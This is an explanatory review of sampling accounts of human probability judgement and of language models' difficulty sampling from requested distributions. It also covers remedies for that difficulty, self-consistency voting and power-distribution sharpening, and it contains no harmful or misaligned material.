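The model uses the same samples for several kinds of answer. Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and a participant's samples are guesses at the number. To estimate the number, they give their latest sample. To say whether there were more than 25, they keep sampling until one answer leads by a set amount. To say how likely it is that there were more than 25, they count the samples for each answer and adjust the result as in the Bayesian sampler, except that the imaginary counts can favour whichever answer was correct last time. If one answer has three real and two imaginary counts, and the other has two real and one imaginary, the first gets a probability of 5/8.

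Correlated samples can explain why wording affects judgements. People give a category a lower probability if the question mentions unusual examples of it, even though the category is the same. In the model, the random walk starts from the examples in the question and is slow to leave unlikely ones. Independent samples would not produce this effect because they have no starting point. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that almost all its predictions need only local, correlated sampling, not its particular algorithm, so the evidence for correlation is stronger than the evidence for several walks that swap places.

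### People who say their samples aloud

A more direct approach is to ask people what comes to mind. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants eight pairs of gambles, in two experiments with 52 and 51 people. For two minutes per pair, participants imagined playing the two gambles in turn and typed each outcome. They then chose which gamble they would rather play for money. On average, they typed about 25 outcomes per gamble.

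Overall, people produced rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. Plotting how often they produced each outcome against its stated probability would give a slope of 1 if the two matched, but the slope was 0.80 in the first experiment and 0.70 in the second. According to the fitted line for the first experiment, people produced a 20% outcome about 22% of the time and an 80% outcome about 70% of the time. The size of the payoff made no detectable difference, which is further evidence against utility-weighted sampling. The first outcome people typed for each gamble showed no such bias, with slopes of 1.10 and 0.93, neither significantly different from 1.

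This complicates the Bayesian sampler, in which samples follow the person's beliefs and the bias comes from the adjustment. If later samples are already biased towards the middle, some conservatism may come from the sampling itself. The variance test would not detect this, for the same reason it can't detect misreading. But if people use only a few samples for each judgement, most of those samples may come before the bias sets in.

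Evidence that the outcomes depended on each other was mixed. In the first experiment, participants repeated the previous outcome 57% of the time, compared with the 63% expected from independent draws at the same rates. The gap was similar in the second experiment. When a gamble had many outcomes, people tended to follow one outcome with another of a similar amount. But the average correlation between successive outcomes was no different from that in shuffled versions of the same sequences, and only 25% to 29% of individual sequences showed a significant correlation. Treating the samples as independent may therefore be a reasonable approximation for simple gambles.

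The outcomes people typed also helped predict their choices. In the first experiment, a statistical model based on the stated probabilities alone predicted 67% of choices correctly, and adding the typed outcomes raised this to 72%. In the second, adding them raised it from 78% to 80%.

Spicer and colleagues warn that the outcomes people type may not be the samples they use when they choose silently. Such choices normally take much less than two minutes, and took about ten seconds in an earlier study with the same gambles. At the pace participants typed, ten seconds would be enough for four or five outcomes, though people can presumably think faster than they type. In the second experiment, participants chose both before and after typing, and their later choices were riskier. Typing may therefore have changed which outcomes they thought about, perhaps by bringing to mind more of the rare large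 prizes.

### Evidence against the Bayesian sampler

If people combine a prior with samples, they should rely less on the prior when they have more samples. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Noisy retrieval of experienced probabilities underlies rational judgment of uncertain multiple events*, found no sign that people do this. Their 96 participants drew as many outcomes as they liked from lotteries with up to four possible payoffs, and on a later day estimated the probability of each payoff they had seen.

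People's answers were conservative, and more so when there were more payoffs. The slope of their answers against the frequencies they had seen was 0.64 for two payoffs, 0.47 for three and 0.43 for four; it would have been 1 if the answers had matched the frequencies. People who had drawn more outcomes did not give those outcomes more weight. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig explain the results by noisy retrieval, in which people remember some draws as the wrong payoff. With two payoffs, their model is the same as the misreading model, and the median error rate of 0.18 implies a slope of 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64. With more payoffs, people made more errors.

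This is a difficulty for the Bayesian sampler but does not refute it, because the experiment counted observed draws and the model is about mental samples. Someone who has seen 30 draws may recall only three when they answer, and the model would then predict the same adjustment as for someone who recalls three after seeing ten. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to vary how many samples people recall, for example by limiting their answer time.

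Both models also predict that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, because the bias raises one as much as it lowers the other. Many experiments have found this, but Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, cite several that found totals above 1. A prior that favours "yes" could explain these totals, but it would add another adjustable number.

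People also give answers that the Bayesian sampler rules out. For example, they say it is certain that a glass of water contains H₂O, but the model's estimate, (S + b)/(N + 2b), stays below 1 even if every sample is a hit. Presumably they reason this out without sampling. Zhu and colleagues accept that people may do so for some questions, and they got similar results when they excluded anyone who had given an extreme answer.

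A different kind of model can also produce a negative intercept. In this model, random noise affects the logarithm of the odds before people convert it back into a probability. Sundh and colleagues found that this model reproduces their results if the noise is large enough. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because it predicts a negative intercept for any number of samples and any b above zero, whereas the other model does so only for some settings. Their preference is reasonable, but the estimates of N therefore depend on people sampling at all.

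### Incoherent answers

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that a day will be icy and frosty, but only a 13.6% chance that it will be icy, is incoherent, and a bookmaker could exploit them. They should be willing to pay 15p for a ticket that pays £1 if the day is icy and frosty, and to sell for 13.6p a ticket that pays £1 if it is icy. They have then lost 1.4p and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays £1, they owe £1 on the one they sold.

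Small samples lead to incoherence when a person draws new samples for each question, because their answers will then clash by chance. Suppose they believe rain has a probability of 0.7, and they estimate the probability of rain from three samples and of dry weather from another three, without any adjustment. The two answers add up to 1 on average, but their sum has a standard deviation of 0.37.

The adjustment adds a bias that does not average out. Suppose a person draws a single day, which is rainy and windy, and uses it to answer three questions with b = 1. They give rain a probability of 2/3, rain with wind 2/3, and rain without wind 1/3. The last two should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1. The person could avoid this by dividing the imaginary rainy day equally between windy and calm weather, which would give 1/2 and 1/6.

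Zhu and colleagues describe a coherent prior of this kind and suggest why people don't use it. In everyday life, it is often unclear whether an event is simple or a combination. Someone at a fair who wants to know their chance of knocking down a coconut may not know whether the coconut also has to stay in one piece. Using the same adjustment for every question is easier, and it still makes most answers more accurate than raw fractions would be. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a little more incoherence does little harm, because people's answers are already inconsistent by chance.

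### Beliefs as tendencies to sample

An agent whose answers vary and contradict each other may still have coherent underlying beliefs. The philosopher Thomas Icard argued in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016) that a degree of belief is a tendency to produce samples. On this view, someone believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain if their mental model of the weather would produce rain in 70% of its runs. They don't need to store the number 0.7 or be able to state it.

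If every sample is a complete imagined day, these tendencies must be coherent. Every icy and frosty day is also an icy day, so the mind can't produce icy and frosty days more often than icy ones. The incoherence arises only when the person draws a few samples and turns them into a number.

One objection is that a person may not have a single tendency. The participants in Spicer and colleagues' experiments produced outcomes at about the right rates at first, then at more even rates. A random walk also depends on where it starts. Icard could define the belief by what the process would produce in the long run, but if people always stop after a few steps, that belief may have little influence on what they do.

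A second objection is that imagining something often is not the same as thinking it likely. A nervous flyer may picture a crash on every flight and still sincerely say that crashes are extremely rare. One could reply that such people discount what they imagine, as in importance sampling, but then their belief depends on the discount as well as on how often they imagine a crash. Similarly, someone can believe that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning because they have read it, without any mental process that produces a win that rarely.

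The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argue in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) that the brain draws samples in roughly the right proportions but doesn't represent probabilities or calculate with them. This would explain how people can be good at tasks that require sensitivity to uncertainty, such as perception and movement, but bad at stating probabilities.

It is unclear how fully Sanborn and Chater's proposal does without probabilities. A Metropolis-Hastings step uses the ratio of two probabilities, so something in the brain has to respond to how much more plausible one hypothesis is than another. Sanborn and Chater can reply that relative plausibility is not a probability, since the values for all hypotheses need not add up to 1. But a person who counts samples, adjusts the total and says "70%" has a probability in mind, and can remember it and act on it. The proposal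 is therefore more convincing as an account of how samples arise than of what people do with them.

### Coherence and accuracy at poker

If people judge probabilities from samples, those who use more samples should be both more accurate and more coherent. If the person who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 draws twelve samples per question instead of three, the typical error of each answer falls by half, from 0.26 to 0.13. The answers for rain and dry weather should add up to 1, and the typical amount by which they miss that total also falls by half, from 0.37 to 0.19.

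In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found that people whose probability judgements were more coherent were also more accurate. They asked novices, occasional players and experts to judge the probabilities of poker hands, and set them an equivalent task about drawing from urns. The relationship held both between the three groups and between individuals. Earlier, smaller studies had found little connection between coherence and accuracy, and some psychologists had concluded that coherence matters little in practice.

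A sampling model reproduced both this result and the earlier failures to find the connection. If the people in a study all use similar numbers of samples, most of the differences between them are due to chance, and a small study can easily miss the connection. But experts also know more about poker than novices, which could make their answers both more accurate and more coherent without extra samples.

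## Whether language models can sample from a distribution they are given

A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, computes its distribution explicitly and draws from it exactly, whereas an experimenter can only infer which distribution a person samples from. But a user who asks the model to "pick heads 70% of the time" wants a draw from the distribution described in the request instead, and most models do this badly.

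### Exact samples of text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes, a neural network reads the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end.

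Suppose that after "Tomorrow will be" the network gives "wet" a probability of 0.7, and after "Tomorrow will be wet" it gives "and" a probability of 0.5. The program then continues with "wet and" 35% of the time. Probabilities multiply in this way for texts of any length, as *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) notes, so picking one token at a time produces an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts. It takes one run of the network per token, with no burn-in and no rejected draws. (This assumes a temperature of 1 and no excluded tokens. Other settings alter the distribution.)

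If a user asks for a coin toss with a 70% chance of heads, the answers will follow that distribution only if the network gives "heads" a probability of 70%, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it does. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that comes up heads 0.5% of the time. The network gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this error, because the program samples exactly from the network's probabilities and those are wrong.

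Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The probability of heads is then the total probability of all replies that end in heads. Some of the randomness can come from the reasoning, but the answer is often already fixed by the time the reasoning ends.

### One draw per request

The most direct test is to send the same request many times, each in a new conversation, and count the answers. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, 100 times for each probability. The model nearly always answered 0 when the requested probability was below 50% and nearly always answered 1 when it was above. At 45%, for example, it answered 1 only 2% of the time. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference, and seven other models behaved the same way.

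The models clearly used the stated probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred some words to others, such as "sun" to "moon", when each had a stated probability of 50%, but it never chose the preferred word when that word's stated probability was 49%.

A step, where the model always chooses the likelier option, would be the best response if each answer were a guess that could be right or wrong. People in the experiments with two lights often matched the probabilities when always choosing the likelier light would have worked better. These models choose the likelier option every time, even when the user has asked them to match the probabilities.

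Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, drew 1,024 separate samples from each of several models that reason before answering. The targets were a random digit, a random number between 0 and 1, and a standard bell curve. For each set of samples they calculated a p-value, the probability that an exact sampler would miss the target by at least as much. The highest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve. The models chose some numbers, such as 7 and 42, too often, and the order of the options in the request sometimes affected their choices.

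*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each combination. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed on one. With so many draws, the test can detect small errors. For a coin that should land on one side with probability 0.7, for example, a model passes only if that side's frequency is within about 3.7 percentage points of the target. But most of the errors were much larger. Five models missed this target by about 32 points, roughly the error from always giving the likelier answer.

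Newer models are not consistently better. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate requests. GPT-4o answered 42 on 78% of them. GPT-5.4 was much more varied, giving its favourite, 73, on only 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. The next table gives the total variation distance between 200 answers and the target, with the distance one would expect from an exact sampler:

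| Target | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.195 | 0.500 | 0.028 |
| Coin with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.300 | 0.026 |
| Random number from 1 to 5 | 0.295 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

Claude's distances are what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

The results also depend on the language of the request. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 tossed a nearly fair coin in Chinese (54% to 46%) but a very unfair one in French and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in Chinese, English and Spanish, but leaned towards heads in French. A model may therefore pass a test in one wording and fail it in another. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) tests the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5, and examines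 how concentrated each model's picks were over 200 separate requests, all sent on 1 September 2026.

### Many draws in one reply

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, where they report that the larger models were surprisingly good at sampling. They told the models how often each of 12 to 54 outcomes had occurred and asked for seven times as many new samples as there were outcomes, in one reply. The samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini were closer to the target distribution than those from Python's random number generator.

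But exact samples should not be that close, because their frequencies vary by chance. If a model was asked for ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and it always wrote seven heads and three tails, it would score better on this measure than an exact sampler even though it wasn't sampling.

Several results suggest that when models give several answers in one reply, the later answers compensate for the earlier ones instead of being drawn independently. Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers per reply, each with a 15% chance of being 1. Ten exact draws would contain a single 1 about 35% of the time, but most of the models they tested produced exactly one far more often. When they asked for two answers, each with a chance of just under 50% of being 1, the first was nearly always 0 and the second nearly always 1. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 in almost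 the same order every time, often alternating heads and tails for a fair coin.

*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2026) examined models' token probabilities as they wrote lists of numbers meant to follow a given distribution. In one group, which included Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, the most likely next number usually had a probability above 0.9, even when no number was supposed to appear more than 20% of the time. The finished lists still roughly matched the target distribution because the most likely number kept changing. In a second group, which included Mistral Small, the probabilities at each step were closer to the target.

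Pournemat and colleagues also checked whether the samples were independent and found correlations in every model's output. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per request, it strongly favoured common outcomes and seldom produced rare ones, which is consistent with the failures on separate requests.

Zhao and colleagues also asked for 1,000 draws in a single reply. The best model then passed on 40% of the distributions, but the median model still passed on only one in 15. The difference from Pournemat and colleagues' result probably comes from the task rather than the age of the models, since theirs were mostly older. Pournemat and colleagues supplied the frequencies and asked for at most 378 samples from a short list of outcomes, while Zhao and colleagues' models had to work from a formula, and many of the distributions were continuous with long tails. Longer lists can also drift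 from the target, as the error rose after about 1,000 draws for the two models that Zhao and colleagues followed up to 2,000.

An overly regular list of draws is fine for estimating an average, and may even be better than a random one. It is unsuitable when the draws must be independent or unpredictable, because someone who has seen most of the list can often guess the rest. The usual goodness-of-fit tests don't detect this problem because they reject samples that are too far from the target, but not samples that are too close to it.

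### Why describing a distribution is easier

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one draw at a time from five simple distributions and got an average total variation distance of 0.52. When they asked it to state the probabilities instead, the distance was 0.03.

A model can learn to state a probability without learning to sample from it. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the one right answer for the probability of heads is "0.7", and the model only has to write it. To sample a flip, the model has to give the token "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" a probability of 0.3. Similarly, a person can know that a fair coin should land heads half the time and still be unable to make up a random sequence of flips.

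Training probably widens the gap. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict existing text, and it does best by giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency. Post-training, which covers the later stages, mostly rewards good answers, so if one answer is best, the model gets the most reward by always giving it.

Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. The average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. For a fourth model, OLMo 2, it rose at each of three successive stages, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra pretraining on code did not raise the distance for Qwen, so the cause seems to be the type of training rather than the amount. However, the pretrained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen also sampled poorly, and all three failed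 on both uneven five-way targets.

The token probabilities show the same change. When Gu, De and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick a random digit without reasoning first, it gave one digit a probability of 66%, while the version without post-training gave no digit more than 14%.

Changing the temperature doesn't solve this problem. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. For some of Jang and colleagues' targets, GPT-4o favoured one answer by more than a million to one. Reducing those odds to 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. Such a high temperature would also make many irrelevant tokens likely. Temperature also can't change which of two tokens is more likely, so it could never make heads the rarer outcome for the 0.5% coin.

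Reasoning step by step doesn't reliably help models sample. To answer heads 70% of the time, a model could choose a random number between 0 and 1 and answer heads if it is below 0.7. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for such a number, the answers clustered around 0.55, so it would nearly always answer heads under this rule. Instructions to reason through an algorithm like this reduced the average distance only from 0.52 to 0.48.

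Further training can help if it rewards the right proportions. Arabi and colleagues had their model produce 64 answers to each request, and gave each answer a reward of

2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other 63 answers)

Suppose the target is 70% heads but 90% of the other answers are heads. Each heads answer then gets a reward of −0.4 and each tails answer gets +0.4, so training makes tails more likely. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, about an hour of training on one graphics processor cut the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target. On families of distributions not seen in training, the error beyond what an exact sampler would show fell by only 36%.

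### Verbalized rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns draws from a convenient distribution into exact samples from the target by discarding some of them. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted it so that a language model decides what to discard, and called the result verbalized rejection sampling. For a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads, it works as follows:

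1. An ordinary program tosses a fair coin.
2. The program tells the model the target probability (0.7), the fair coin's probability (0.5) and the result of the toss, and asks whether to accept the result.
3. If the model accepts, the program records the result. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The correct probability of accepting a result is

target probability / (M × fair coin's probability)

where M is the largest ratio between the two probabilities for any outcome. Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept every head, and accept tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7. Of 14 tosses, about seven are heads, and the program records all of them. It also records three of the seven tails, so seven of the ten recorded tosses are heads.

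The model still has to make a random decision when the coin lands tails, which models do badly, but an error in that decision has a smaller effect on the result. Xiao and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 often left out M. Without M, the acceptance probability for tails would be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 instead of 3/7, an error of 17 percentage points. Heads would then make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of the recorded tosses, which is only 7.5 points too low.

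"Flipping Against All Odds" tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each. When the models were asked for samples directly, each model's frequencies were off by about 20 percentage points on average. With verbalized rejection sampling, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed samples, Llama 3.1's average error fell to 6 points, and in most cases the other models' errors fell by more than half. An exact sampler would be off by about 3 points on average with 100 samples.

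Part of the improvement came from the wording. When Xiao and colleagues used the new wording but replaced the coin toss with a fixed result, Llama's average error was about 12 points. Telling the model to include M in the full method made the results slightly worse, so correct arithmetic was not the reason for the improvement. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the algorithm, which limits the error a biased decision can cause.

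The method needs the model's decisions to be at least roughly random. A model that responded in steps, as those in Yang and Zhang's tests did, would reject every tail because the correct probability of accepting tails, 3/7, is less than a half, so it would record only heads. With a target of 0.6, the correct probability is 2/3, so the same model would accept everything and its results would match those of a fair coin.

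### Giving the model random numbers

A program that would otherwise toss a coin for the model can give it a random number instead, so the model has no random decision to make. Gu, De and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each request and asked for a sample based on it. For example, given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can multiply the number by seven to get about 4.5 and choose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a bell curve. The task required only arithmetic, which models can do well.

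A model that can run code can call a random number generator. When Gu, De and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the code was reasonable, but separate requests kept producing the same number, apparently because the generator started from the same seed (the initial value that determines its whole sequence) each time the system ran new code. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and requests sent at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu, De and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that keeps its state between requests.

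Without tools, a model can try to make its own seed. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model first writes a complicated string and then calculates its choice from it. This can work because small amounts of randomness add up. Suppose each of 16 characters independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code number. The sum of the codes is then odd almost exactly half the time, so checking whether it is odd works as a fair coin toss. But a model's characters are not independent, and the model has to calculate the sum correctly. When Gu, De and colleagues asked models to choose their own numerical seeds, the models chose some seeds more often than others and the bias returned.

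### Which uses need accurate samples

A model needs accurate sampling if its answers have to occur in the right proportions or be hard to predict. For instance, some researchers simulate survey respondents by describing many different people to a language model and asking how each would answer. Real people who fit the same description vary in their answers. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question about the same imaginary person 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Across 100 questions from American opinion polls, the simulated results had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones.

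Asking the model once to estimate the whole distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. A program could then draw any number of exact samples from that estimate, but the estimate would still be 0.22 away from the truth. For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person in context, Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the question and the order of the options, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

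Games can require a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random so that an opponent can't exploit a pattern. Gu, De and colleagues asked models to protect four servers by inspecting one at a time, and told them to choose each equally often. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will attack the server inspected least. Against a guard who chooses evenly, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D only 0.1% of the time, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

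The need for randomness isn't always so obvious. Yang and Zhang told five models that 1,000 fragments of genetic code had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B, then asked them to assign another fragment that fitted both genes equally well. The models worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, then almost always chose B. Over 1,000 such fragments, gene A would get almost none instead of about 400. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 medical quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions, GPT-OSS-120B put 55% of the correct answers in position C. A student who always chose C would get more than half the questions right without reading them. An ordinary program could make the random choice in both cases, but somebody has to notice that one is needed.

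Many uses don't need accurate sampling. If someone wants to know which of two routes is probably quicker, a model that always names the more likely one is more useful than one that names it 70% of the time. Searches for new ideas need variety, but usually not in exact proportions. Gu, De and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer programs. A biased mixture of proposals is good enough there, because an automatic test keeps the improvements.

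## Repeated answers and Markov chain sampling in language models

A language model that can't simulate a biased coin toss on request still samples exactly from its own distribution over texts. A program can use this by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. It can also run a Markov chain over whole solutions to sample the model's most probable solutions more often. Both methods take extra computation but no extra training, and both make the results worse when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

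### Voting over repeated answers

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method in which a model writes several solutions to a problem, each with its own reasoning, and a program returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that the method brought strong gains in accuracy for the models of the time, which made frequent and unpredictable errors.

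Suppose a model gives one answer to a problem with probability 0.45, another with probability 0.35 and a third with probability 0.20. The table shows how often a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random:

| Samples in the vote | Right answer has probability 0.45 | Right answer has probability 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 64 | 81% | 18% |
| 400 | 99% | 1% |

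A majority vote over many samples almost always returns the most common answer, whether or not it is right. In the earlier calculations for the driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, a larger vote never lowered accuracy because the driver's posterior was assumed to be correct. A language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be correct.

If half the questions in a set are like the left column and half are like the right, single samples are correct 40% of the time on average, and votes over 64 samples are correct about 50% of the time. So voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on half the questions.

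### Hard questions and small models

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered every question at least 64 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

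The 57% and 66% figures include every decrease, however small. A question that a model gets right 3% of the time and the vote never gets right counts as much as Qwen's worst case, in which accuracy fell by 47 points. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a vote to be at least as good as a single answer on every question.

Agreement among the samples poorly predicted whether the most common answer was right. Where Qwen's samples agreed most, that answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

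The probability of the final answer token didn't help either. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the letter it gave was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter, because the preceding reasoning had already determined the answer. Bahuguna found no detectable difference in this measure between right and wrong samples to the same question.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

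A vote among samples can pick the right answer even if most samples are wrong, provided the wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026) measured how scattered they are in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using 74,944 samples from eight models on five sets of questions. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without reasoning first. Both modes use the same network, so differences in training can't explain the results.

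The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If six of a model's eight answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two "15", then 7 of the 15 possible pairs match and the measure is 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised it for both models on all five sets of questions. For the smaller model it went from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Althoubi also compared only the questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The measure rose in all nine comparisons that were possible, so the increase is not only because reasoning removes errors on easier questions and leaves the harder ones.

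This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for models that reasoned and 3.5 for models that didn't, but in both cases it removed about a quarter of single-sample errors.

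Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. This can only be part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was trained as a reasoning model.

Weighting samples by confidence doesn't reliably improve a vote. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote. The weighted and unweighted votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

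*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) did find a gain in a much larger test. The study took 128 samples from a very small model on each of 12,032 questions and divided them into 16 groups. A group whose samples disagreed passed much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This method was right on 42.2% of questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote. The majority vote was taken among the 16 groups' answers, with ties counted as wrong, so a plain vote over all 128 samples might have narrowed the gap.

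### How much strong models gain

Loo asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 250 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Using 20 samples instead of one raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which is one question. On MATH-500, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% right with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. (Another model call picked the most consistent answer from the samples, so this was not quite a plain vote.)

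Loo concludes that voting is now mostly wasteful. That is fair as a judgement about token use, because 15 samples take about 15 times as many tokens as one. But raising accuracy from 98% to 99.6% also removes four out of five errors, which could justify the extra tokens if each error had serious consequences. Three samples already remove three out of five.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than 15 samples. Loo takes this as evidence that extra samples add noise, but the drop could also be chance, since so few questions were near the borderline.

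### When to stop sampling

A program can take fewer samples by stopping once one answer leads the others by a set number, as in the stopping rule that Vul and colleagues considered for people.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.90 and two others with probability 0.05 each. Sampling until one answer leads by two takes between two and three samples on average and finds the most likely answer more than 99% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, a lead of two is weak evidence. The odds that the leader is the more likely of the top two answers are (0.45/0.35)^T for a lead of T, so 95% confidence requires a lead of 12, which takes about 109 samples on average. This stopping rule therefore saves the most samples on easy questions.

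Loo describes a 2023 stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, that stops sampling when the answers converge. It cuts the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. Another rule, from 2024, reportedly saved about 70% of samples. Sakai and colleagues mention a 2025 rule by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which comes with a mathematical analysis of how reliably a vote finds the model's most common answer.

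The most common answer can still be wrong. If the right answer has probability 0.35 and a wrong one 0.45, the program that samples until one answer leads by 12 returns the wrong answer about 95% of the time. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least six agree and otherwise continues to 64. It used 40 samples per question on average for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always taking 64. The rule reduced computation but still voted on questions where voting lowers accuracy. Choosing perfectly when to vote and how many samples to use would have raised accuracy by perhaps 10 to 14 percentage points over a single sample.

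### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Instead of drawing many solutions and counting, a program can draw a single solution from a distribution that favours probable ones more strongly. If p is the model's probability for a complete text, the power distribution gives each text a probability proportional to

p^a

where a is greater than 1. With a = 4, probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become 0.0410, 0.0150 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum gives 71%, 26% and 3%. One draw is now right 71% of the time if the commonest answer is right, and 26% if the right answer is the one that had 35%.

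Here each answer corresponds to one text. Real models can reach the same answer through many different texts, in which case the power distribution and a vote can disagree. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer through nine different solutions, each with probability 0.05, and the right answer through a single solution with probability 0.35. The wrong answer's total probability is 0.45, so it wins a vote over many samples. But 0.35⁴ is about 270 times as large as nine times 0.05⁴, so the power distribution almost always gives the right answer.

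Lowering the temperature has a similar aim, but it sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a solution begins with "Factor" with probability 0.4, after which the rest is certain, or with "Expand" with probability 0.6, after which there are two equally likely ways to continue. The three complete solutions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With a = 4, the power distribution gives "Factor" a probability of

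0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.61

At a temperature of 1/4, the program compares only the first words and gives "Factor" a probability of

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.16

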